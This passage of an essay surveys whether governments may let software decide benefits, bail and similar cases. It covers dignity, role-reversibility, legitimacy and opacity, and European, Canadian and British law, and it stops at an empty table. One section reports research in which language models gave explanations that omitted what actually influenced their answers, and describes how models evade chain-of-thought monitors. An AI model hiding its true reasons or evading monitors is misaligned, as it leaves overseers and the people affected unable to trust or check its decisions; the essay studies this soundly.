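His claim that computers will always lack compassion is also harder to apply now that language models can write a kind letter. Whitton told the European Parliament that AI can "simulate, but never embody" compassion, which he traced to human evolution. A good enough simulation might do for a claimant who only needs the decision to take her hardship into account, but not for one who needs somebody to care about her.

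### A judge who could stand in the dock

Many people defend human judgment by arguing that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) find this plausible but expect the argument to weaken as machines improve. They base their own case on democratic equality, arguing that those who make decisions in a democracy should themselves be exposed to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts her neighbour knows that another jury could one day try her, and she can think "there but for the grace of God". A robot judge does not meet this standard, in their view, because it cannot become a defendant.

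In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim that the argument would justify keeping some decisions for people even if machines were better by every utilitarian measure. They add that being able to change places with the person being judged makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

The argument that decision-makers should be able to change places with the people they judge relies mainly on the example of juries, and it suits other public decisions less well. An official who rules on asylum claims is normally a citizen of the state she works for and will never have to ask it for asylum, and a man who decides maternity benefit claims is in a similar position. If such role-reversibility were always necessary, these decisions would already be undemocratic when humans make them. If officials only need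 to imagine themselves in the applicant's place, role-reversibility does not ensure that they will, since many officials who could change places with an applicant never try to imagine it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a different objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that democracy needs role-reversibility when people judge, but only because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, if judges are less cruel because they could be tried themselves, a legislature could get the same restraint from software by limiting the sentences it may impose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that judgment by equals is part of self-rule, and that a mild sentence from a machine is still not judgment by equals. That reply works only if equality between judge and judged matters in itself, and not just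 for what it prevents.

### The dignity argument

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), grants the technocrat even more. She asks what would be lost if a machine always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. People are entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to everyone simply as a human moral agent.
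2. When a decision may change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to judge her particular case and take responsibility for the judgment, aware of what it will mean for her.
3. An automated system cannot take responsibility in this way.
4. So a state that leaves such a decision to an automated system fails to respect her, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka calls the requirement in step 2 "bearing the moral weight". A signature does not meet it, because an official who merely passes on the software's result has not made the judgment her own. Susienka thinks people who hand over such judgments also lose some of their own dignity. Having to apply a law to an actual person keeps people asking whether the law is just, and citizens who stop asking may stop feeling responsible for their society.

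She defends step 3 by pointing out that AI has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She adds that even if a machine could one day bear moral weight, it would lack the obligations that a judge already has to a defendant, or a doctor to a patient. Critics of her conclusion therefore do better to challenge the first two steps.

Some people think dignity is too vague an idea to be useful. *Dignity*, a book chapter on the ethics of AI, considers the charge that the word merely stops conversations. It concludes that human rights advocates can sensibly put dignity above other values in extreme cases such as torture. An impersonal letter about a benefit is far less extreme. Few people would deny that a claimant deserves respect, so the dispute is about what respect requires.

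Susienka says that a person deserves a judgment about her own case, rather than a report on people who resemble her in a few ways. But officials also sort people into groups, as a Dutch official did when he assumed that a student with a car could pay for an education. Personal knowledge is no safeguard either. One girl lost part of her grant because officials knew she could sew. Susienka also claims that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, which is too strong. A doctor who recommends an operation relies on what happened to earlier patients, and people don't consider this disrespectful to the current patient.

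These examples don't settle whether the wrong lies in using a machine or in how people are treated. Suppose that two offices correctly refuse the same claim. In one, an official questions the claimant about her marriage in a crowded room, plainly disbelieves her and gives no reason for the refusal. In the other, software refuses the claim, the letter explains why in plain words, and a person answers when she calls. Only the official humiliates her. Automation may spare some people humiliation, because a parent who gets child benefit automatically does not have to plead for it.

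Susienka can accept all this. On her view, a human decision is necessary for respect but does not guarantee it, so the rude official also fails the claimant. She must still say that the automated office wronged the claimant because nobody there took responsibility for refusing her. One could reply that the minister who approved the software took responsibility for all its decisions at once, just as a legislature does when it sets a fixed fine. That seems enough for a speeding ticket but much less adequate for life imprisonment, since the minister has never heard of the prisoner.

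The argument is therefore strongest where a decision is both grave and moral, and Susienka limits it accordingly. She claims a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which. Her concerns also apply mainly to predictive and generative AI, so they largely exclude software that applies fixed rules to child benefit. Where the argument does apply, the state would have to give officials enough time as well as keep them in their jobs, because nobody bears the moral weight of a decision if each official has only ten minutes per file.

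Solove and Matsumi (2024) offer another answer to the objection that humans decide badly too. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. Software also tends to rely on what it can count, which changes the decision itself. An assessment of how well someone copes at home, for example, may become an assessment of how many stairs she can climb. Unlike Susienka's argument, this one would weaken if software learned to handle what is hard to count.

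### When the evidence favours the machine

Humanists are committed to evidence as well as compassion. Whitton closed his speech with Bertrand Russell's remark that the good life is "inspired by love and guided by knowledge". The Luxembourg Declaration urges people to be ambitious in using AI, and it makes protection from harm a foundation of every system. Suppose independent tests showed that software wrongly refused 40 of every 1,000 valid disability claims, while officials wrongly refused 60. Keeping the decision in human hands would then deprive 20 more people in every thousand of support they are entitled to.

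Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds the same conflict in legislation. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, although she sees significant evidence that automation works in such fields, including health care and public administration. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, ask why European data-protection law should limit automated decisions at all if they are faster and more accurate than human ones.

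In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) describes a case in which people did worse than an algorithm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the task had a far lower hit rate. Neither Susienka's argument nor Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's would support the city's choice, because finding a bad pipe does not involve judging anyone.

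Huq also recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the worry seriously but argues that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of reasoned and individual consideration, and wider effects on society. (Susienka nonetheless lists him among the supporters of such a right.) He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for AI ones.

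Evidence cannot settle the whole dispute, because it can show how many people each procedure fails but not what a human hearing is worth. A humanist can rationally accept the 20 extra mistakes, but she owes those 20 people an explanation of what the human decision achieved that justified their loss. That explanation is easier to give for a prison sentence, where being judged by an equal may matter a great deal, than for a benefit that someone needs to pay the rent.

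How much a humanist would have to concede to better software depends on which claim she makes:

| Claim | What more accurate software would change |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions that deeply affect lives must always stay in human hands (Luxembourg Declaration) | Nothing |
| Computers must not make important decisions, because they lack compassion and wisdom (Weizenbaum) | Nothing, unless computers acquired both |
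| A judge must be able to change places with the judged (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Nothing, unless machines could also be defendants |
| Someone must bear the moral weight of a life-changing decision (Susienka) | Nothing where the right applies, but the public decides where that is |
| People should have the final say in criminal sentencing (Tasioulas) | It would strengthen the case on the other side without removing the loss |
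| Algorithms miss moral and emotional considerations (Solove and Matsumi) | The claim would fail if they stopped missing them |
| Diagnosis may go to whoever is more accurate (Tasioulas) | It would favour the software |

Only the declaration's claim is absolute, because the word "always" leaves no room for other considerations to outweigh it. Tasioulas's claim about sentencing does not depend on how accurate the software is, but other considerations can still outweigh it. Nothing in Tasioulas's or Susienka's work supports an absolute claim about every decision that deeply affects someone's life.

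Huq would keep machines away from ethical and morally charged judgments, which brings him closer to the humanists than his rejection of a general right suggests. He and the humanists disagree about which judgments those are. He includes welfare decisions and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing among the tasks machines could feasibly take on. Tasioulas thinks a bail decision usually involves several competing values, so a court that asks only whether the accused will return leaves out part of what it should decide.

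## The democratic objection to rule by systems citizens cannot follow

A democrat can accept that software decides correctly, and even that it treats claimants kindly, and still ask what entitles the state to impose those decisions on people. David Estlund raised this question about rule by human experts, and Danaher later raised a version of it about algorithms. Sætra's defence of technocracy did not answer Estlund's objection.

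### Who will know the knowers?

Estlund's target is epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. Estlund (1993), in *Making truth safe for democracy*, breaks the case for it into four claims:

1. Claims about what a society should do are often true or false.
2. Relatively few people know these truths significantly better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.
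4. Enough other people can recognise who they are to put them in power and make that power legitimate.

The fourth claim usually goes unstated, but any practical plan to put the wise in charge depends on it.

Estlund accepts that political claims can be true and that some people know better than others what a country should do. Many democrats deny one of these claims, saying that votes merely express preferences or that nobody knows better than anybody else. But anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust believes that at least one political claim is true, and nearly everyone thinks that some people have terrible political judgment. Estlund also rejects the argument that democracy is justified because it improves citizens' characters. Taking part in politics may make people more public-spirited, but probably only if they believe that the system makes good decisions. A wiser government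 might also prevent atrocities, which would matter far more than improving anyone's character.

Estlund's objection to the fourth claim is that outsiders have trouble recognising political wisdom. A driver can tell which of two mechanics is better because she knows that a car should run smoothly. Voters have no such test for politicians, who disagree about what the country should aim at. Some voters may still identify the wise correctly, but Estlund holds that the state owes all reasonable citizens reasons they can accept, and these citizens will disagree about who the wise are.

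The third claim faces a related problem. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, however much the doctor knows, and most people have never consented to their government. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In a debate hosted by Cato Unbound (2006), he argued that if knowing what the law should be gave people the right to make it, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true. The same objection applies to rule by economists, even if they are right about policy.

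Estlund does not let objectors whose views are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race may rule another, block a government in this way. Legitimate power has to be acceptable to everyone else, including people who are mistaken. He leaves the boundary of this group largely open. This matters because an epistocrat could say that anyone who doubts well-tested expertise is being unreasonable.

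Results still matter in this theory. If only fairness counted, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because nobody can change the outcome. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A proper trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. Democracy has authority for a similar reason, because it does better than chance and is the most reliable procedure that all the qualified views can accept, although more reliable ones may exist.

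According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy while agreeing that superior knowledge does not justify giving anyone power. He would deny the vote to uninformed and irrational people on the principle that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. A technocrat could use this principle to take decisions away from careless caseworkers, but would still need a separate justification for giving software authority over those decisions.

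Estlund's argument is strongest against experts or machines that choose a society's goals. It is weaker where a legislature has set the goal and anyone can check the results. People can check whether a defendant returned to court about as easily as whether a car runs, so reasonable citizens have less reason to doubt a system that predicts court appearances well. Few public decisions have such a simple test. In the home-care example, citizens who all wanted accurate awards could still disagree about a system that prevented most severe shortfalls but gave almost everyone too little.

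### From epistocracy to algocracy

Danaher thinks a government makes the epistocrat's move whenever it adopts software because the software reaches better results than people do. This requires no permanent ruling class. As Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a group can know better about only a few decisions, or only for a while. From Estlund, Danaher takes the idea that a government must justify its procedures in terms people can understand. His own argument is short:

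1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates opacity, the subject of his argument, from a more familiar worry he calls hiddenness, which is that the state collects or uses people's data covertly and without their consent. That is a complaint about privacy, and the European Court of Justice upheld one like it in 2014, when it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data for up to two years. A government could fix either problem without fixing the other. An agency might use only the facts that applicants chose to put on a form and still be unable to say why its software refused one of them. Another might secretly buy people's shopping records but apply a rule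 that is easy to understand.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to show how opacity can develop. Warehouse staff traditionally shelved similar goods together, so a worker who wanted a book looked among the books. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which reduces waste and moves stock faster. The workers know the purpose of the system, but they cannot find anything without its directions. Danaher expects something similar in government, where agencies may, for good reasons, adopt one system after another until nobody can follow how the systems work together.

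In his view, citizens need to know more than what a system is for. A taxpayer may know that the software picks out likely tax evaders, but if the state is to coerce her as an equal, she must also be able to examine and criticise the factors the software uses. She does not need to understand every line of code. Even this moderate standard is hard to meet, because companies protect their software as a trade secret and agencies keep theirs confidential so that people cannot game it. Machine learning makes the standard harder to meet, and so does layering new programs on old ones, as in the Dutch benefit software.

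Some people would blame the programmers rather than the programs. Danaher replies that even the programmers may not understand a system. If they do, citizens are still ruled by experts.

### Why resistance is costly and repairs fall short

Evgeny Morozov has urged people to politicise the problem and sabotage the systems. Danaher doubts that this would work, because data-gathering devices are everywhere and people barely notice them. He also thinks it would often be wrong. Tax authorities are short of staff, and software finds patterns of evasion that inspectors miss, so giving it up would leave less money for public services. Tal Zarsky expects software to be less prejudiced than officials, and suggests that some of the unease about it comes from a privileged majority who prefer human profilers because they can rely on bias in their own favour. Danaher does not endorse this suggestion, but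 he thinks governments must weigh any loss of understanding against gains in results and fairness.

That concession weakens his first premise. If comprehension were strictly necessary for legitimacy, no amount of recovered tax could make up for losing it, so the premise can only mean that comprehension matters a great deal.

Danaher then considers several ways to use the software while keeping its decisions understandable. The most obvious is human review, which European law already required in some form, but a reviewer can do little with an opaque system. The law could permit only interpretable models, but governments might then lose some of the benefits, and the companies and agencies that profit from opaque systems would resist. The change would be especially hard once agencies depended on those systems. "Interpretable" also tends to mean interpretable by trained specialists. Claimants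 and judges would have to take the specialists' word for what the model did, which would replace the threat of algocracy with that of epistocracy.

In 2013 Danaher proposed using drugs or brain implants to improve people's ability to take part in public decisions. He now finds this inadequate. Raising everyone to the level of the cleverest living people would put citizens on equal terms with specialists, but it would not help anyone follow a process with billions of components. Enhancement might work if combined with a law that kept systems simple enough for specialists to understand. But the technology may not arrive in time, the rich might get it first, and people would still have to study the systems. He also rejects having citizens monitor the state with wearable cameras, because recordings do not explain how an algorithm reached its result.

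Danaher's last option is partnership with machines. Everyone could have a personal AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them. When he was writing, teams of people and computers were reportedly playing the best chess, which suggested that people could keep up by working with machines. But top players could weaken these teams by second-guessing the computer too often. Citizens might likewise do best by obeying their assistants without understanding any more than before, and they would depend on whoever built the assistants. Merging human minds with the systems might bring real understanding, but Danaher doubts that the individual citizens whom legitimacy is supposed to protect would survive the merger.

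Part of this option now exists, since anyone can paste a refusal letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. The chatbot can make the official language clearer, but it has no information beyond the letter about the system that refused the claim.

### Is opacity really what makes power illegitimate?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher's argument is too simple. He thinks opacity can make government illegitimate only through its consequences, when opaque rule violates obligations and the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense, so standards of legitimacy designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate, not that it is legitimate.

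Volkov asks about a political system that an algorithm oversees. But when a benefits office buys software, the office still has a duty to explain a refusal, even though the software has none. It cannot escape that duty by choosing a tool that makes explanation impossible. Volkov's point therefore weakens Danaher's argument most where no person or agency remains in charge. Where an agency is still in charge, the point may even help the argument, because it shows that the wrong is the agency's failure to meet its duty to people.

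The philosopher Chomanski, writing in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2022, begins by strengthening Danaher's case. He imagines a town that invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. An algorithm that anyone could understand after enough training is open to the public in much the same nominal sense. Poor people can least afford the training, and they are often the people the system is used to judge. Most voters will not bother to learn, because one vote has little influence and many never expect to deal with the system.

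Chomanski then argues in the other direction, describing a queen who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry and anxious to please the nobles. She begins to consult a sage who never explains her advice, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. Chomanski thinks her subjects should welcome the sage. They should also welcome it if the queen developed a reliable instinct she could not put into words. So, he argues, they should accept her deferring to the sage whenever the two disagree, provided this makes her just as accurate.

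Chomanski adds that real judges are less transparent than they appear. He cites a review by Goodman-Delahunty and Sporer, who found that the reasons judges gave for their sentences did not reliably show what had influenced them. In one study of bail, judges mentioned many considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski concludes that opacity is not a serious obstacle to using algorithms, and that governments should look at whether algorithms improve social outcomes.

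The story of the queen supports a weaker conclusion than this. A subject she condemns on instinct can still demand that she defend the verdict, and can blame her if she refuses. The story also assumes trustworthy auditors who can tell whether verdicts are correct, but a real agency often has no independent record of the right answers. The evidence about judges is more damaging because it undermines the assumption that people lose access to the real reasons for a decision when a machine takes over.

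Expert agencies raise the same difficulty. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models, yet many democracies let central banks set interest rates. Danaher replies that this dependence is a compromise, not something to value, and that data-mining may make it worse by widening the gap between experts and citizens. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues more precisely that central banks stay accountable because the gap between them and their overseers is limited, so the overseers can judge their performance. Under a vastly more capable system, the different parts of accountability would tend to fail together. This is a good reason to worry about superintelligence, but a weaker objection to a program that ranks tax returns, because a parliament could hire a statistician to examine one.

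On this view, a citizen does not have to follow the system herself, provided that someone independent of the agency can follow it and raise the alarm. Seth Lazar argues for a broader requirement of publicity. As MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes it, people in general must be able to find out how power governs them and to challenge it if need be. But citizens who rely on intermediaries have to trust them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two common remedies for opacity, disclosing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result, both create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. For example, a woman who learns that she would have qualified with a lower income still has to trust whoever produced that explanation, and it does not tell her whether income should have counted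 so much.

Whether officials understand what they are carrying out also matters. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government institutions as places where officials with different views oppose one another, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. Coglianese considered it an advantage of software that, unlike some officials, it does not quietly resist laws. But this is dangerous when the instructions are unlawful, because software will carry out an order that an official who understood it could refuse.

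### The non-delegable core

Some decisions may need a person even if every overseer understands the system perfectly. Zeynep Engin and David Hand call these decisions the non-delegable core. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, include decisions that involve any of the following:

- fundamental rights
- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
- moral judgment that depends on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance.

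Individual decisions on bail, welfare and child protection can be among the core decisions that a person must take part in making. Supervising the system from a distance or reviewing its results afterwards is not enough.

Engin and colleagues base their objection on responsibility and leave open how well software might decide such cases. They contrast their view with that of Weizenbaum, who thought that computers lacked compassion and wisdom. They argue that public power is legitimate only if identifiable people answer for it and can face sanctions or lose their posts, and if an unbroken chain of authorisation connects them to the public they represent. Software cannot bear responsibility, so if the chain ends in software, nobody is accountable. Better software makes the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that performs well. Engin and Hand call this the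 accountability-capability paradox.

Susienka also wants somebody to take responsibility, but she bases this on the respect owed to the person whose case is being decided, whereas Engin and colleagues base it on the public's control over those who govern.

Engin and colleagues argue that no rule can settle the core decisions in advance. This is their reply to a technocrat who might object that decisions made under rules written by people are already human decisions. When software applies a principle to circumstances that the people who wrote the principle never anticipated, those people have not decided the result.

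This reply works well for contextual moral judgment but less well for the rest of the list. A speeding fine is coercive, but the law can specify it completely, and the legislators who set the amount knew what would happen to a driver caught at that speed. Taken literally, the list would put every automatic fine in the core. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out the boundary in particular fields. That boundary would be easier to defend if a decision entered the core only when it needed judgment, with rights, coercion and irreversibility as measures of what was at stake.

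They also reject using a second AI system to check the first, because this lengthens the chain without ending it in a person. The objection they consider strongest is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these gains are real, but reply that the gains improve what the system does without making anyone answerable for it.

Engin and colleagues weaken this answer with their own description of older forms of government. They say a minister used to be personally responsible for every decision made under her authority, although no minister could have read all the files. If that arrangement was legitimate, it is not obvious why a minister could not take responsibility for a computer's decisions in the same way. They could reply that the minister exercised her authority through an official who had decided the case and could explain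 it to her. But then it matters whether anyone can explain the result, so their argument still faces the problem of opacity.

Engin and colleagues extend the core to patterns of decisions as well. When a social media platform removes or demotes one post, the effect may be small, but millions of such decisions can narrow what a public is able to discuss. Nobody could take part in every decision, so they ask for an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and can correct it, which is a much weaker demand than having a person decide each case.

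### Reasons in plain words

Language models can write reasons for a decision in ordinary language, which seems to answer Danaher's complaint that citizens cannot understand such decisions, though not the complaint that they cannot take part in them. Agencies have a strong incentive to use the models this way. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without a comprehensible justification look arbitrary even when they are correct, which erodes people's belief in the authority behind them. But a well-written letter could restore that belief without revealing the actual grounds for the decision.

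Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' explanations were faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful.

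Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how another Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Written reasoning can be more informative when a task is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had more trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed to write out intermediate steps to solve the problem. A complicated pension calculation may require such steps, but a bias against foreign-sounding names can affect a public decision without appearing in any of them. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave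 differently, but an agency cannot assume that they do.

Human judges, too, can give reasons that differ from their real ones, as Chomanski's evidence suggests. The stated reasons are still useful, because an appeal court can overturn a judgment if they are legally unsound, whatever the judge was really thinking. A model's stated reasons could serve the same purpose if the agency had to defend them as its own. But such an appeal would not catch an improper influence hidden behind an acceptable reason.

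With software, an agency can look for such influences by changing an entry in the file and running the system again. If a letter gives an applicant's savings as the reason for a refusal, but the system still refuses her when a tester lowers the savings figure, the letter's explanation is incomplete. Where the law is precise enough, the agency can avoid much of the problem by letting a rule-based system decide and using the language model only to put the recorded grounds into plain words. An official can then check the letter against the record before sending it.

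## The case for delegating under legal conditions

Legislatures already give power to bodies they cannot supervise case by case. A parliament that creates a benefits agency will never read the agency's files, and judges see only the few decisions that somebody appeals. People who take a middle position between the technocrats and their critics start from this fact. They think a state may let software make some decisions under certain conditions, which they look for in the law that already governs human agencies.

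### Lessons from the railways

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces administrative law in the United States back to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Setting a fair freight rate took more expertise than judges or legislators had, but they could not easily control a commission whose work they did not understand. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap.

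American lawyers came to accept delegation by attaching legal conditions to it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set railroad rates unless Congress had clearly given it that power, which Congress did in 1906. Judges who could not tell whether a rate was correct instead checked whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. To let judges check this, the commission had to hold hearings and base its decisions on a written record.

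In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws lessons from this history for handing decisions to AI. He is writing about the governance of AI itself, such as deciding when a company must test a model for dangers, but a benefits office could apply the lessons too. It would ask whether the legislature had given the system a limited task and a clear principle to follow, and had kept the most important choices for people. It would also ask whether the system gives its true reasons and considers all the evidence, and whether the people affected had a say. Caputo adds that relying on someone more competent is not always a mistake, since Congress could not do the agencies' work itself.

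The comparison between software and an agency has limits. A court that sends a decision back to an agency is addressing people who can change their minds and who may lose their jobs if they ignore the court. Software changes only when somebody changes it, so the conditions have to bind the agency that uses it. The test for true reasons is also hard to apply to language models, because their explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually reveal more about their reasons than courts can learn about an official's.

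### Citron's technological due process

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron had applied the same legal tradition to simpler software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Americans have two main procedural protections against agencies. Before an agency takes away someone's benefit, it normally has to tell her why and give her a chance to answer. Before it makes a general rule, it normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. Citron argued that automated systems undermine both protections, because they often decide individual cases without recording which rules they applied, and because programmers who misread the law effectively make new rules.

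Colorado's benefits system was one of her main examples. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. As a result, the system refused Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. No legislator or senior official had chosen those limits, and nobody had invited comments on them. Because people had written every rule, an outsider could have found the errors by reading the rules, but the state had not published them.

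Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a refusal letter could state them. Officials who hear appeals would learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too readily, and would have to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's result. Agencies would publish their source code and test it on invented cases before using it. Citron would let computers apply fixed rules, such as an age limit, but would generally leave standards that call for discretion, such as "reasonable" care, to people.

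Citron also answered the objection that these safeguards cost too much. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Citron argued that when courts weigh the expense of having an expert examine a program for one claimant, they should also count the benefits to others, because the same error may affect thousands of people and correcting it once helps all of them.

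### Caputo's fourth settlement

Caputo worries that safeguards accumulate. When the American environmental regulator last revised its limit on fine particles in the air, it took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page introduction to the rule. Each safeguard made some decision easier to check, but together they made government slower and harder for ordinary people to follow. Caputo calls this burden the scrutability tax, where scrutability means how easily people who took no part in a decision can understand it and find out who was responsible.

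He thinks AI could lower the tax because it can work through long records cheaply. A court could use it to find the assumptions behind a pollution limit, and a claimant could get a letter about her own case instead of a standard form. How much AI should do depends on the kind of decision:

| Kind of decision | Example | Role for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many cases under fairly definite criteria | Benefit claims, permits | Process applications, flag unusual cases, explain results |
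| Technical rules based on complex evidence | Air quality standards | Summarise and translate the evidence, and leave the judgment to experts |
| Choices between values on which reasonable people disagree | Privacy against security | Set out the options and who gains or loses, but not choose |

He firmly opposes letting software settle value-laden choices, because no technical system can supply democratic approval. An agency that let software make these choices would be guilty of what he calls "values laundering", presenting a moral choice as a neutral calculation.

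Caputo proposes three changes to American law to keep AI under control in the other cases. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system that records its purpose, tests and versions. They would have to follow a legal procedure before making an update that in effect amended the rule a system applies. Courts would defer to agencies on the basis of proper audits of their systems, rather than general expertise. The rule on updates would address what went wrong in Colorado, where changes to code altered people's entitlements without any procedure. Deference to audits is riskier, because an audit can miss a bias that the software shares with the officials it is compared with.

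The classification also makes benefit claims look simpler than they often are. Caputo uses disability claims to illustrate decisions with little discretion, yet someone still has to judge how much a fluctuating illness stops a person from working. An agency that instructs its software to count only the bad days a doctor has recorded has made a value judgment within a routine decision.

### The European rules

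The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A government can therefore lawfully automate decisions about a benefit by passing a law that includes such protections. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, also need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

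The word "solely" could have let agencies easily avoid the right by having an official approve whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In 2025 it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

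In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal also makes clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It keeps the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would affect a benefits office less than a bank.

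The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide public benefits, asylum or court cases. Designers must make it possible for people to understand a system's limits, disregard its result and stop it. Public bodies must assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. Before first using the system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and how those people could complain. People harmed by a decision can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the act does not generally require a person to make the decision.

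These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment that Whitton opposed in Brussels has delayed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, and the first of the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027. Whitton's worry that older systems would escape the rules applies less to public authorities, because the original act gave them until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

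The AI Act has a larger gap for public decisions. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a system like Colorado's could make thousands of errors without breaching the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR does cover such software, because it applies to any automated processing.

### Impact levels in Canada and looser rules in Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since 2020, also covers software that only assists an official. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels according to the harm it could do. The levels range from I, where the effects are minor, brief and easy to reverse, to IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV an official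 must make the final decision, and the requirements for outside review and senior approval become stricter.

This is the clearest attempt in any of these laws to match the safeguard to the stakes, but a department that has taken enough precautions, such as consulting outsiders and checking its data, gets 15% taken off its risk score. Level III begins just above 50%, so a system that scores 55% before the deduction falls to Level II, where no official has to make the final decision. Better testing may well justify less supervision, but it would not satisfy Susienka, who thinks a person must take responsibility for a grave decision. The directive is also a government policy rather than a statute, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament.

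The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, but they must tell people about those decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a human intervene. The old restriction still applies mainly where a decision uses sensitive data. Under the act, a decision is automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". A mere signature should not count as meaningful, but a minister can specify by regulation what does.

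These four laws would treat a child benefit that follows fixed rules quite differently from disability support:

| Law | Child benefit | Disability support |
| --- | --- | --- |
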